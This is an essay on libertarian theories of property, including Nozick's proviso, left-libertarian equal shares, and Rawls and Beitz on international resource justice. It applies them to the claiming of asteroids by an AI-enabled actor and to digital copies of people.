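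This example fits asteroids better than the waterhole does. An actor that reaches an asteroid thirty years before anyone else deprives nobody of it during that time, but afterward it keeps others from something they could have used. On Nozick's reasoning, a title might last about as long as the actor's lead, which is far less than the permanent property that right-libertarians usually defend. He offered the idea tentatively, though, and only to keep others from falling below their baseline. The lead would also be hard to measure. Nozick noted that people rarely try to reinvent what they know exists, and rivals would likewise have little reason to build spacecraft for asteroids somebody else already owned.

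### Buying what one could not claim

On Nozick's account, a company cannot avoid the proviso by buying resources instead of appropriating them. He argued that if nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may appropriate some and buy the rest. Every title carries what he called the "historical shadow" of the proviso, so owners may not transfer their property into a collection of holdings that breaches it. They also may not use their property, alone or with other owners, to push people below their baseline.

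Nozick expected this rule almost never to apply, because the price of a scarce thing rises as one buyer accumulates it. But he could imagine exceptions. A buyer might make secret bids to every owner at once, so that each sells believing plenty remains for sale elsewhere. Or a natural disaster might destroy every supply but one.

An AI-enabled actor could make the secret bids much more easily than any buyer Nozick had in mind. Software agents working through hundreds of subsidiaries could approach thousands of farmers and holders of water rights in the same week, without any seller knowing about the others. Rising prices would also do little to deter a buyer whose income from space was many times the value of the world's farmland. Each sale would be voluntary and honest, so a libertarian who examined the sales one at a time would find nothing wrong, even though together they would breach the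 proviso.

The shadow covers only some of what such an actor might buy. Computer chips are manufactured goods, so buying every chip on the market resembles buying the researcher's whole supply of the drug, provided the materials remain available to others. The shadow does cover farmland, fresh water and mineral deposits, because they come from nature and others used them before. Even then, whether a purchase breaches the proviso depends on how it affects other people. A company that bought most of the world's farmland would not breach it if it sold food cheaply, but would if it covered the land with solar panels and left people unable to feed themselves, even if it had never tried to buy every field.

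### The same claim measured against two baselines

The argument so far depends on the *baseline*, the situation against which we compare people's position after an appropriation. Nozick admitted that he had not settled where the baseline lies, but he described it as so low compared with what a society with private property produces that people would fall below it only in a catastrophe or on a desert island.

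Suppose each person has 100 units of goods while the asteroids lie unused. One actor then claims all the asteroids, and trade with it raises everyone else to 120 units. If people had shared access to the asteroids, or if a rule had opened them in stages so that others could claim some later, everyone else would have reached 180.

Nozick compares 120 with the 100 that people would have if the asteroids had stayed open to all and unused. Each other person is 20 units better off, so the claim passes and the actor owes them nothing. The result is the same whether the actor gains 50 units or 50 trillion. If we also compare 120 with 180, as Cohen's objection requires, the claim fails by 60 units a person.

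Cohen first described a case that satisfies Nozick's proviso. Someone encloses a common beach, picks up the litter every night, and charges a dollar a day. If all the visitors prefer the clean beach at that price to the free beach as it was, they have no complaint under the proviso. Cohen then asked why the free beach should be the only alternative that counts, and gave an example with two people. A and B both live off common land, from which A gets *m* bushels of wheat and B gets *n*. A takes so much of the land that B can no longer live off the rest, then hires B at a wage of *n* + *p*. Better organisation raises the harvest, and A keeps *m* + *q*. Cohen compared this with what would have happened if B had taken the land first.

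| Situation | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays in common use | *m* | *n* |
| A takes it | *m* + *q* | *n* + *p* |
| B takes it and organises as well as A | *m* + *p* | *n* + *q* |
| B takes it and organises better | *m* + *q* + *r* | *n* + *p* + *s* |
| B takes it and cannot organise | *m* | *n* |

Here *q* is larger than *p*, *p* is at least zero, and *r* and *s* are positive. Nozick's condition allows A's claim in every case, because B never gets less than *n*. Yet if B is as good an organiser as A, A gets the larger share only because A moved first, and B might have held back out of consideration for A. In space, a country that made no claims because it read the Outer Space Treaty as forbidding them would have no complaint under Nozick's proviso against a rival that ignored the treaty.

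If B is the better organiser, A's claim leaves both of them poorer than they could have been, but it still satisfies the proviso. Cohen also imagined a case in which only B can organise the work and does so for a wage. A then profits while contributing only the claim. The owner of the asteroids could likewise leave the mining, and even the design of the mines, to other firms.

A defender of Nozick would answer that nobody took the 60 units from the others, since they never had them. The claimant never had them either, so Nozick needs some reason why the party that moves first should decide who gets the gain. Cohen argued that Nozick simply assumed the world was open to whoever took it. Someone who thinks people jointly own the earth, or have equal claims on it, would reject that assumption.

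A libertarian can reach Cohen's verdict without going that far by applying the stringent requirement. Under staged access, each of the others would have gained 80 units through claims of their own. The actor's claim ended that chance and gave them 20 each, so the actor would have to provide each of them another 60 to make up the loss.

Even the weaker requirement may eventually rule out the claim. The baseline of 100 assumes that nobody else would have used the asteroids. If other people would have reached them after thirty years, and free use would then have brought everyone to 130, a claim that leaves others at 120 no longer meets the requirement.

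Cohen acknowledged a serious difficulty with his objection. If an economic system must leave nobody worse off than they would be under any alternative worth considering, almost certainly no system passes, because somebody would always have done better under another one. He concluded that we must give up testing whole economic systems this way. A libertarian could reply that we cannot use a test that every system fails to judge claims to asteroids.

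This reply does not refute the example, in which everyone except the claimant would do better with shared access, but it does show that the comparison needs some restriction. Confiscating the richest person's fortune and dividing it would also benefit everyone else. One reasonable restriction is to count only rules that apply to everyone alike and that people could have adopted before anyone made a claim. Shared or staged access to the asteroids would qualify, because nobody owns an asteroid yet.

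*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* grants Cohen's argument against Nozick and falls back on Narveson's view that acquisition needs no proviso. That avoids the objection but gives up Nozick's explanation of why the owner of the waterhole may not charge what they like. A libertarian who wants to keep that explanation would do better to dispute the figure of 180. Shared access might discourage investment so much that nobody mined anything, leaving people at 100.

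### Schmidtz on the harm of leaving things unowned

In *The Institution of Property*, the philosopher David Schmidtz gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In response to people who think that every appropriation leaves less for those who come later, he asks "compared to what?" and argues that latecomers usually do worse when nobody may claim anything.

He argues partly from history. The English settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 got to America early, but hardly anyone today would trade places with them. The poorest people now live decades longer than the settlers did. First arrivals use up the chances to be first, but by making resources productive they greatly increase what others can buy. *Property* (2018) likewise argues that it is much better to arrive after others have done the appropriating.

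The other part of Schmidtz's argument concerns resources that everyone may use. On coral reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, some people fish by pouring bleach into the water, which suffocates the fish and kills the reef. A fisherman who refrains does not save the reef for his children, because the next one destroys it. To protect the reef, someone must have the power to keep others out. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the Lockean proviso *requires* people to take it out of common use, rather than merely permitting them to.

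His argument applies more strongly to some resources in space than to others. Low orbits resemble the reef, since every operator gains from adding satellites while all of them share the risk of collisions. The platinum in an asteroid does not deteriorate if people leave it alone for fifty years, though they have to do without it in the meantime.

Schmidtz's reasoning also gives little support to a single owner of everything. The Jamestown settlers' successors could buy from, or work for, many competing owners. A company that held every asteroid would compete only with mines on Earth, and could keep its prices just low enough to undersell them. Part of the gap between 120 and 180 might come from this lack of competition.

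Schmidtz also does not claim that the power to exclude must belong to one private owner. He says it is secondary whether fishermen restrict access to a reef individually or as a group. In one of his examples, the fur trade led the peoples of Labrador to hunt too many animals, so families marked out separate plots but privatised only the pelts. A hungry hunter could still kill a beaver on another family's land and eat it, provided he left the pelt where the owners would find it.

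Some of his other evidence counts against sharing output regardless of work. Jamestown's charter promised every settler an equal share. Two thirds of the original 104 settlers died before their first winter, and in 1611 a visiting governor found starving colonists bowling in the streets. Output reportedly rose sevenfold after he gave them individual plots in 1614. A system of shared access that let nobody keep what they produced might therefore never reach 180. Staged access would avoid this problem if claimants kept what their own sites produced.

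Schmidtz separates the rules of a property system from the moves people make within it. A claim that looks arbitrary by itself can be legitimate because the rule that allows it benefits people generally. First possession has often been such a rule, but largely because no one could take everything. If an AI-enabled actor could, the rule might no longer produce the benefits that justified it. Such an actor might still make everyone far richer than they are today. That is a good reason to let the asteroids be used eventually, but it doesn't show that one owner should have them all when others could share the work and the gains.

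### Mack's protection of the power to act

Eric Mack defended the assumption that the world began unowned, but he thought the usual provisos compared the wrong things. He asked how many microchips equal a hectare of rice paddy. He also doubted that anyone could say which state of nature to use for the comparison, since the world offered people different things before and after the last Ice Age. In *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (2009, first published in 1995), Mack therefore started from people's rights over their own talents and energies.

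As *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers, 2021) reconstructs his argument, Mack reasons that self-ownership rights would be worth little if others could make it impossible to exercise them. People's powers are powers to do things *in the world*. Suppose Adam owns a magic wand, and whenever Zelda reaches for something she needs, he makes it fly away. He never touches her or anything she owns, but he makes her powers useless, and Mack holds that this wrongs her. The *self-ownership proviso* forbids people to use their property in ways that severely disable others' powers to act in the world.

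Mack's proviso differs from Nozick's in what happens after a breach. Under Nozick's account, an appropriation that makes others worse off without compensating them creates no legitimate title. Mack thinks that the owner of the only waterhole still owns it but may not let people die by denying them its water, just as the owner of a knife may not stab anyone with it. Bornschein (2018) writes in *The self-ownership proviso* that Mack's approach is appealing because it promises to let right-libertarians avoid the extreme results of having no proviso while remaining consistent.

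Mack presumes that nobody's powers have suffered in this way in a market economy. Someone can rebut the presumption by showing that the range of work open to them is strikingly narrower than defenders of markets would expect for a person with their abilities. He thinks a natural monopoly or an effective cartel might cause this.

An actor that owned every asteroid would have a monopoly in space, but Mack would probably accept its claim because people on Earth in the example could keep working as before. Settlers who depended on the actor's ice would have a stronger case against it, as would everyone if it also bought most of the Earth. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* dismisses the charge that libertarian self-ownership is a mere formality, on the grounds that this would be true only in Cohen's odd world of two people, where one owns everything. An actor with enough machines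 might come close to owning everything in a world of eight billion people.

Suppose a machine can do every task of a healthy, willing warehouse worker for less than the cost of her food. Under Nozick's proviso, she cannot complain about the machine, because he does not count losses from competition. She could complain only that other people own all the land on which she could have fed herself. If nobody will hire her and she has nothing to live on, she is worse off than she would be in a world without private property. Nozick's view would then entitle her to compensation, but only enough to match what she could have got by living off unowned land.

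Mack's two statements of his proviso lead to different conclusions about a worker whose labour has no market value. In the first, he judges her opportunities by what someone with her abilities should expect in a well-functioning market. If her labour is worth nothing there, she should expect no offers, so her lack of them shows no fault in the market. Applied literally, this test would leave her unprotected when she most needed it. But Rodgers quotes a later statement by Mack that the economy must be at least as receptive to a person's efforts as the world before property would have been. An economy that neither employs her nor leaves her any land fails the later test, because she could have fished, gathered and planted in that world.

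Rodgers thinks Mack cannot avoid this comparison with nature. He argues that we can't tell whether others have disabled someone's powers unless we know how those powers would have worked otherwise. The worker's case supports him, since comparing her only with other people in the same market hides her loss. Rodgers also warns that without the comparison, people might acquire a standing claim on what others produce, which Mack has always rejected.

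On this second reading, a pension might not be enough. Mack is concerned with people's ability to use their powers, and someone who receives an income but is not allowed to build or grow anything is still idle. The pension would suffice if owners were willing to sell land and tools to her. If they refused, Mack's proviso would support a right of access even for someone who had plenty to eat.

### Wendt's demand for enough

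Fabian Wendt, who calls his position moderate libertarianism, asks whether people have enough, regardless of what they would have had in a state of nature. Wendt (2022), in *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property*, argues that people should own themselves and be able to acquire property because they should be able to live by pursuing their own projects. He holds that private property is a convention that serves this purpose and is justifiable only if it satisfies his *sufficiency proviso*, which requires a system of property to ensure that everyone has enough resources to pursue projects.

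This version helps the warehouse worker most. She need only show that she cannot pursue any project with what she has, not that anyone disabled her powers or that she would have fed herself on open land. The same holds for someone too ill to work, who would have been no better fed in a state of nature than in the market. Wendt leaves open how society should meet the threshold. In a summary of his view, he mentions a guaranteed basic income as one possibility, and adds that one could argue that an anarchist society would meet the threshold without a welfare state.

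The proviso is less helpful against the actor that claims the asteroids. If 110 units are enough to pursue projects, a system that gives everyone 120 is just, even though they could have had 180. If 150 are enough, the system falls short by 30 units per person, but society could make up the difference from any source and leave the asteroids with their owner. Whether the system is just therefore depends heavily on how much people need to pursue projects, which may change. In an economy run largely by machines, someone might need computing power as much as food.

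Rodgers, in *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso*, argues that Wendt has not established his proviso. In *Caring about Projects, Responsibility, and Rights*, Wendt replies to the charges that he derives rights from good consequences and relies on too demanding an idea of caring about others' projects. He thinks both charges rest largely on misunderstandings. *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) argues instead that the proviso is too weak, because stopping at a threshold is incompatible with Wendt's own reasoning about projects. This objection has some force. A person with 180 units can usually pursue projects that are out of reach with 120, so if the ability to pursue projects justifies property, it is unclear why having more should stop mattering at a threshold between the two.

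Wendt protects the worker so well by relying on a conception of self-ownership that he describes as weaker than the standard libertarian one. A strict libertarian who rejects that conception has no reason to accept the proviso Wendt builds on it, whereas Nozick's waterhole example does not depend on weakening self-ownership.

### Compensation, access and total capture

If the actor's claim had pushed everyone else down to 90 units, Nozick's proviso would require a payment of 10 units each. If they have 120, it requires nothing, so it cannot justify a general charge on asteroid mining. Wendt's proviso allows payments that bring people up to the threshold of sufficiency, even if those people lost nothing to the miner. The stringent requirement allows a larger charge, up to 60 units each in the example, because it also protects people's chance to acquire things.

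Rights of access best fit the waterhole case and Mack's proviso. The company that controls the only ice near a lunar settlement could keep its mine but would have to supply the settlers at a price they could afford. Mack would go further where owners shut people out of productive activity altogether. Labrador's rule about pelts and meat suggests that such a right can be narrow. For instance, settlers might take water to drink while the mining company kept the exclusive right to make rocket fuel from the ice.

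Nozick, Mack and Wendt would each let one actor own all of something in some cases. Nozick bars total control of a natural necessity, whether claimed or bought, if it leaves others below their baseline. He would let one company hold all the asteroids as long as nobody else needed them, though his remarks about the remote discovery would support a title that expires. Mack restricts how owners use their property, so he would sooner open a monopoly's property to others than break up the monopoly. Wendt would limit the holding only if people could not otherwise have enough.

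The stringent requirement comes closest to barring total capture. The actor could take every asteroid only by compensating people for all the chances it ended, including people who might have arrived decades later. If it could not work out what it owed them, or could not pay, it would have to leave some asteroids for others.

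## Equal shares in natural resources

While Nozick, Mack and Wendt ask whether a claim leaves other people below some minimum, left-libertarians ask whether it exceeds an equal share. Nobody made the asteroids, they argue, so nobody has a better claim to them than anyone else, and a company that takes more than an equal share owes everyone else for the excess. Because left-libertarians also accept self-ownership, their argument is the most direct attempt to show people with libertarian views that a general charge is justified.

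Right-libertarians object that such a charge takes the product of someone's labour. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, accepts this objection in the unusual case where a woman weaves clothes out of her own hair and the state takes half of them for the needy. Because she used nothing but her own body, the state has violated her self-ownership. But a farmer also needs land. If she had bought hers on condition that she give half of each harvest to the hungry, the state could enforce that condition without violating her self-ownership. Otsuka suggests that anyone who takes land from nature may take it on a similar condition.

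These examples show that self-ownership is compatible with a charge on land, but not that land is actually subject to one, which right-libertarians deny. Appeals to liberty don't settle the matter either. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson*, concedes that both left- and right-libertarian property rights are compatible with the greatest equal freedom from interference. Each side therefore needs a further argument about natural resources.

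### From ground rent to a global fund

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that a farmer owns the improvements to a field but not the earth itself, and so owes the community a ground rent. He wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Henry George later proposed a single tax on the rent of land. The legal scholar Barbara Fried describes this tradition as a kind of left Lockeanism. In *Left-Libertarianism* (2004), she notes that the philosopher Hillel Steiner went further than George by making the fund global.

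Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, starts from the fact that people cannot make anything from nothing. Every satellite and every bar of platinum is ultimately made from natural resources, so its owner's title can be no better than the title to those resources. He also holds that everyone has a basic right to equal freedom. A company with more than an equal share of natural resources forcibly keeps others from using what they would otherwise be equally free to use. He concludes that owners must pay the value of the natural resources they hold into a fund, and that everyone in the world has a right to an equal share of it.

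Steiner regards this payment as redress. Many libertarians deny that strangers have an enforceable duty to help each other, but they agree that people who violate others' rights must compensate the victims, and Steiner's argument relies only on the second principle. He would pay each person's share as a lump sum so that people could decide for themselves how quickly to spend it and what risks to take.

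Narveson would answer that everybody was equally free to claim a resource first. The disagreement is about whether equal freedom requires equal shares or only that nobody interferes with anyone who tries to claim one. Narveson's answer is more convincing for a field that any neighbour could have ploughed than for an asteroid that only one company could reach.

### What a site worth 1,000 would owe

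Suppose a company claims a mining site that would sell for 1,000 in its natural state. It builds a mine, and the site is now worth 5,000. Steiner (2011), in *The Global Fund*, sets the tax at 100 per cent of a site's unimproved value, which is its market value minus the value added by human effort. The company therefore owes 5,000 − 4,000 = 1,000. If building the mine cost 3,000, the company is still 1,000 ahead after paying the tax. Better machines might raise the value of the mine to 10,000, but the tax would stay the same. It would rise only if the unimproved site became more valuable, for instance because a settlement grew up nearby.

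Steiner makes states liable for this tax, as the owners of territory. The Outer Space Treaty bars any state from owning an asteroid, so the company would have to pay the tax on one.

Someone also has to value the bare site. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne’s Reply to Eric Mack*, would use its competitive value, the price it would fetch in a suitable auction or free market. He agrees with Mack that this value depends on what people can do with the resource. This is a problem where one company has a long lead, because if no one else can reach the site, others have little reason to bid and the company might win it for almost nothing. An annual charge that officials reassessed as rivals caught up would partly solve the problem.

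The charge could instead fall on the use of resources, or on both use and ownership. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (Casal 2011) defends a scheme that taxes either one. Steiner replied that a further tax on use would reduce revenue from the ownership tax. If the company in the example also expected to pay 300 on the ore it removed, it would bid at most 700 for a site otherwise worth 1,000. The fund would still receive 1,000 in total.

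Some large users, however, claim no site. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, describe someone who owns no natural resources but destroys them on a massive scale. This would not be unjust under a proviso that covered only appropriation, so they apply theirs to use as well. Under their proviso, SpaceX could owe compensation if its satellite network filled its orbits with debris, even though it does not own them, to everyone who had lost the use of them.

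### Three ways to divide the same claim

Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne agree that a claimant owes something to others but disagree about how much and to whom. Suppose ten people, including the company's owner, have a claim on the site's 1,000. One of them, Ruth, has an illness that makes living well more expensive for her. The ten would have equal chances of a good life if Ruth received 280 and the others received 80 each.

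Steiner gives everyone 100. If Ruth's illness were genetic, he would help her in a different way, because he counts the genetic information parents pass on to a child as a natural resource. Parents would pay tax on its value, so those whose children had better genes would pay more, and the fund would divide the proceeds equally. But he refuses to make healthy people compensate sick people as such, since that would force healthy people to use their abilities for others' benefit.

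Otsuka would give Ruth the 280. His proviso lets people take unowned resources only if everyone else can still acquire an equally *advantageous* share, measured by the level of welfare it makes possible. He argues that this takes nothing from the healthy. Letting Ruth acquire more unowned land would not violate a healthy man's self-ownership, unlike transplanting his kidney into her. People may use their shares as they choose, so if two equally capable people start with equal shares, and one invests while the other relaxes on the beach, the second has no claim on what the first has earned.

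Vallentyne's pricing method also yields a charge of 1,000. But Fried describes an earlier argument of Vallentyne's that lets society charge whatever it could have demanded if it had collectively owned all natural resources. As a monopolist, society could demand the user's full benefit. In the example, that is 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000, which would leave the company with no gain. Vallentyne would use the fund to compensate people like Ruth for poor natural endowments. He thinks it an advantage that the size of the fund limits what we owe them.

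Fried is right that the full-benefit charge is a strained reading of equal shares. It would make two companies with identical sites pay different amounts just because one had better engineers. A right-libertarian has much less reason to object to the charge of 1,000, which anyone would have had to pay for the same site.

To show how his scheme could support people who cannot work, Otsuka imagines an island where the disabled own all the beaches and the able-bodied own the farmland. The able-bodied want to visit the beaches, so they trade food for access, and nobody has to work for anyone else against their will. Similarly, people whose labour had become worthless because of machines could own lunar ice and lease it to mining companies, but they could live on the rent only as long as the companies needed the ice. Otsuka recognises a similar difficulty on the island, where the able-bodied might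 want nothing that the disabled own. In that case, he would tax only able-bodied people who had been properly convicted of crimes in court, and use the money to support the disabled.

### A model in which equal shares leave people poorer

Equal shares might reduce the total available to share. *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann and Ogden, 2018) builds a formal model to compare two rules for claiming land. Under the *right-libertarian proviso*, a household may claim any unowned land. Under the *left-libertarian proviso*, it may claim no more than an equal share, which is half when there are two households.

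The households, A and B, each want two goods. One, like wild apples, always takes the same labour to gather. The other, like wheat, takes less labour on improved land. In the first period, A can improve land at no cost, while the cost to B is too high for B to do so. The household with this advantage keeps it in the next period with probability *p*, and otherwise it passes to the other household. Both can work for wages and buy land at competitive prices.

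With no limit, A claims and improves all the land in the first period. With equal shares, A takes half and the rest lies idle. The consequences for B over two periods depend on whether the advantage passes to B:

- If B remains disadvantaged, B is at least as well off with no limit. B could not have used the idle half, and any land B buys from A is better for having been improved.
- If B becomes the advantaged household, equal shares give B free but unimproved land, whereas with no limit B has to buy improved land from A. B prefers the second arrangement only if improvement raises productivity enough.

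Kogelmann and Ogden prove that over two periods B does better with no limit if improvements are valuable enough or the advantage is persistent enough. They also prove that after enough periods both households do better with no limit, even if neither condition holds. They argue that this remains true if A may claim more than half and pay B for the excess, because any such payment leads A to leave some land unimproved at first.

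Kogelmann and Ogden conclude that two common reasons for equal shares fail. The first is an objection to inequalities that arise from luck, but even under equal shares A stays richer merely because A happened to be able to improve land first. The second is a commitment to whatever is best for the worst-off, but in the long run they do best under the rule with no limit. Someone who still prefers equal shares has to accept a more equal world in which everyone is poorer. Kogelmann and Ogden set aside the view that everyone should hold a stake in the world, and they are unsure whether their results affect arguments about domination.

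The result is good evidence against a strict cap that leaves resources idle until others can use them, but weaker evidence against a charge. In the model, A pays a fixed sum for extra land, whatever that land is worth. The mining company would still build its mine after paying 1,000, because the mine would be profitable, but a fixed charge of 2,500 would stop it. A charge that followed market value would also tend to be low while only A could improve land, and to rise once B could too.

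The model's assumptions also fit an AI-enabled actor poorly. The model assumes that A owns all the land but does not charge a monopolist's price. Kogelmann and Ogden acknowledge that monopoly would favour equal shares, though they expect their long-run result to hold as long as some profitable trade remains. The model also assumes that both goods require human labour, so B always has wages to buy land with. If machines did all the work, B might have nothing to offer in exchange. "Enough periods" could also mean several generations, some of whom would be worse off throughout their lives.

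Steiner has a further defence because he bases the payment partly on the loss of freedom. A thief who invests stolen money and leaves his victim richer has still wronged her. The model therefore cannot settle the question for anyone who accepts that taking more than an equal share violates a right.

### Spafford's stricter proviso

Jesse Spafford thinks that left-libertarians allow too much appropriation. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, Spafford (2023) starts from the Lockean proviso that many right-libertarians accept, and argues that almost no claim to an external thing satisfies it. On his account, a claim fails if everyone's respecting it would leave even one person worse off than if the claimant had never existed. For example, enclosing a fishpond may save the stock and benefit nearly everyone, but not someone who wanted fish only this month.

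Spafford rejects Nozick's comparison with a world without private property. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life, but during the operation a nurse hides a small metal sphere in the patient's chest. The patient is better off than she would have been without the operation, but that does not justify hiding the sphere. He argues that the benefits of property as a whole likewise cannot justify a particular claim that harms someone.

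Spafford adds a second condition, that the claim must not leave anyone worse off even if the owner enforces it selectively. For example, an explorer might claim a waterfall where a hiker would like to swim every morning. The hiker's sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever, so she is better off if the explorer always keeps her out. But the explorer could let her swim once and then exclude her, leaving her with soapy water and no more swimming, which is worse for her than if nobody had claimed the waterfall. Spafford holds that this possibility alone defeats the claim. Since almost any owner could enforce a title selectively, he concludes that almost nobody owns any natural resources.

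Spafford's argument preserves self-ownership, though in a weaker form than libertarians usually defend. If you need my kidney and I refuse, you are no worse off than if I had never existed, since you would not have had my kidney then either. But if I am blocking the door to your office, you are worse off, since without me you could have gone in. Spafford therefore concludes that I have a right against your taking my kidney but no right against your pushing me aside.

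This concession suggests a reply for defenders of property. Spafford keeps self-ownership by removing the parts that breach the proviso, and they could treat external ownership the same way. The explorer might own the waterfall but have no right to enforce that ownership selectively at the hiker's expense. Spafford's reasoning would then support restricting what owners may do, but would no longer rule out ownership itself.

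Spafford's comparison may also permit some claims in space. He does not count you as worse off for losing fruit that you could never have reached. He doubts that any real claim to an external thing is permissible for this reason, but a claim to an asteroid that only one company can reach might be, until somebody else could get there. As with Nozick's remote discovery, this would support a title that expires.

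### Whether the theory is definite enough

Fried doubts that we can learn much from self-ownership about which rights people have. Suppose I blow smoke in your face. If you have a right to stop me, you gain control over your body and I lose some control over mine. We each own our own body, so self-ownership does not settle who should win. She finds the same uncertainty over taxation. Some writers think self-ownership rules out almost all taxation, while others think it permits taxes of up to 100% of a person's earnings.

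In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* (2005), Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka replied that self-ownership has a definite core. They define it as the strongest set of ownership rights over oneself that is compatible with others having the same rights over everything else. My owning a hammer does not permit me to smash your car with it, because I would need your permission to use the car, so my right to the hammer does not conflict with your right to the car.

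Vallentyne and colleagues concede that the definition leaves some questions open. For example, stronger rights to compensation for victims mean weaker protection for wrongdoers against losing what they own. A strict reading also has absurd results, such as that a firefighter violates your rights by accidentally sending a chip of stone flying that flicks your hand. They therefore prefer a looser version that can allow exceptions, for instance where the risk is very small or the harm trivial. The looser version still rules out seizing someone's organs, and it is definite enough for a dispute about asteroids, where nobody's body is at stake.

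Fried's other objection is more serious for claims in space. She argues that left-libertarians keep enlarging the stock of things that everyone must share, until the theory is "liberal egalitarianism in drag". George would have shared the value of land. Later writers added inherited wealth, language, science and working markets, and one suggested including a culturally transmitted work ethic. An AI company's systems learned from an enormous body of human writing. If that writing belongs to the common stock, so does part of the 4,000 that the company added to its site, and the company would owe more than 1,000.

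Vallentyne and colleagues answer that left-libertarianism, like liberalism, is a family of theories, and they gladly accept that some of these are liberal egalitarian. That defends the name but does little to reassure a right-libertarian who fears that the charge will keep growing. Their definition of natural resources is more reassuring. It covers only things without moral standing that no human has transformed, so a rule that used it would leave the 4,000 alone.

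Fried also asks why a state may give people more because they lack talent if it may not take more from others because they have it. This objection applies to Otsuka's 280 for Ruth but not to Steiner's equal payments. Vallentyne and colleagues reply that talented people might plausibly deserve more of what they help to produce, but that talent is a much worse reason for a larger share of what nobody produced. The reply succeeds if the fund contains only the value of natural resources. In *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005), Fried maintained both of her main charges.

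### People who arrive later

The size of an equal share depends on how many people there are. Steiner and Vallentyne imagine ten people with natural resources worth 90 units, so each may hold 9. When twenty more people arrive, an equal share falls to 3 units, and each of the first ten must give up or pay for everything above that. Ownership of natural resources is therefore never final, even for someone who took only a fair share at the time.

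It is less clear that people owe anything to those who will be born only after they die. Many libertarians hold that only beings who can make choices have rights, and people who do not exist yet cannot make any. Steiner and Vallentyne assume for the sake of argument that future people have rights. They then divide shares among individuals rather than generations, so if a first generation of ten people is followed by a second of twenty, the first may use up a third of the value of natural resources, not half.

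They also assume that the number of people is finite and known. Nobody knows how many people will ever live, and if the number is very large, each person's share of a deposit of ice could be close to nothing. An annual charge partly avoids this problem, because the fund can divide each year's rent among the people alive that year. But ice that a company has removed and used will earn no rent later, so the fund would have to save some of the proceeds, or the company would have to leave something of equal value.

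Steiner and Vallentyne allow this kind of substitution. They speculate that people today may leave their successors enough knowledge and technology to make up for the oil they burn. An AI company could make the same argument about its inventions, but only the ones it leaves for everyone to use. Vallentyne and colleagues describe another left-libertarian version, in which the resources people leave unowned at their deaths must be at least as valuable as those they acquired. Because a company can exist indefinitely, the rule would have to use a fixed date for companies instead.

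### People who can be copied

Suppose someone can make new people at will. Ten people share a fund of 1,000 and receive 100 each. One of them makes 90 digital copies of himself, each able to think and choose as he does. If the fund pays everyone equally, each of the 100 claimants now receives 10. He and his copies together receive 910, and the share of each of the other nine people falls from 100 to 10.

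Steiner and Vallentyne's account of deliberate procreation suggests how to treat copying, which they do not discuss. In their example, two people have 30 units each, and one of them creates a third person. The new person has a right to 30 units, which the creator must provide. This leaves the creator with nothing, while the other person keeps 30. For simplicity, they assume that new people arrive as fully formed adults, which is unrealistic for children but fits digital copies well.

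Under this rule, the man with 100 units could afford one copy, but only by giving up his whole share. But Steiner and Vallentyne say that if a creator cannot pay, everybody else must, because new people do not lose their rights through their creator's poverty. He could therefore spend his 100 units, then make the copies and leave his neighbours to provide for them. A law could prevent this by requiring him to set aside a full share for each copy before making it. Copying himself would then neither drain the fund nor make him money.

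Copying also makes it harder for Steiner to explain why a digital person would own itself. If people own what they make, parents would seem to own their children. Steiner replies that parents also use genetic information, which nobody made, so the rule for natural resources can limit their rights over a child and end them when the child grows up. A company that built a digital person would have used no such information. Its machines contain natural materials, but the company may already have paid the fund for those.

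So on Steiner's reasoning, it is unclear why the company would not own the digital person. A left-libertarian could declare that everyone capable of choice owns themselves, however they came to exist. Steiner resists this for children because it overrides the principle that labour creates ownership. But without such an exception, a digital person might count as part of the company's property and have no share of natural resources.

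## Claims of justice between countries

Most countries have neither advanced AI nor rockets that could reach the Moon. If an American or Chinese company starts mining there, do people in Ethiopia or Belgium have a claim to part of the gain? Steiner would pay every person the same amount from a global fund. Other philosophers base their theories on countries and the rules between them, and many argue for less than an equal share. They mostly had oilfields and farmland in mind, so some of their arguments may fail for resources outside any country's territory.

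### What countries would agree to in ignorance

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that fair rules for a society are those its members would choose without knowing their own class, talents or wealth. He called this imaginary situation the *original position* and thought that people in it would accept only inequalities that benefited the worst-off. He then imagined representatives of different countries choosing rules for international relations without knowing how large or strong their own country was. He expected them to adopt familiar rules, such as keeping treaties, but none about sharing wealth.

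Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, argued in 1979 that these representatives would want more:

1. Natural resources are spread unevenly, and nobody deserves to be born above an oilfield.
2. The representatives know this, but not whether their own country has many resources or few.
3. A country with very few might be unable to feed its people or maintain just institutions, however hard it tried.
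4. So the representatives would protect themselves by agreeing that resource-rich countries must share with resource-poor ones.

Beitz called this the *resource redistribution principle* and meant it to hold even if countries never traded. Because they do trade, he also proposed applying Rawls's rule about the worst-off to the whole world. Brian Barry objected that trade alone does not make people partners in a common enterprise, since even prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *International Distributive Justice*, 2013). His objection does not apply to the resource principle, which is more relevant to asteroids because no countries yet cooperate in mining them.

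Suppose that one of ten countries will be able to mine the asteroids, for a gain of 1,000, but their representatives don't know which. Without a rule, each country has one chance in ten of getting 1,000 and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth 100 on average. Suppose a rule of equal sharing would discourage some mining and reduce the total to 800, so that each country would be sure of 80. Only a cautious representative would prefer the rule. Rawls assumed that people choosing such basic rules would be very cautious, and Beitz's conclusion partly depends on that assumption.

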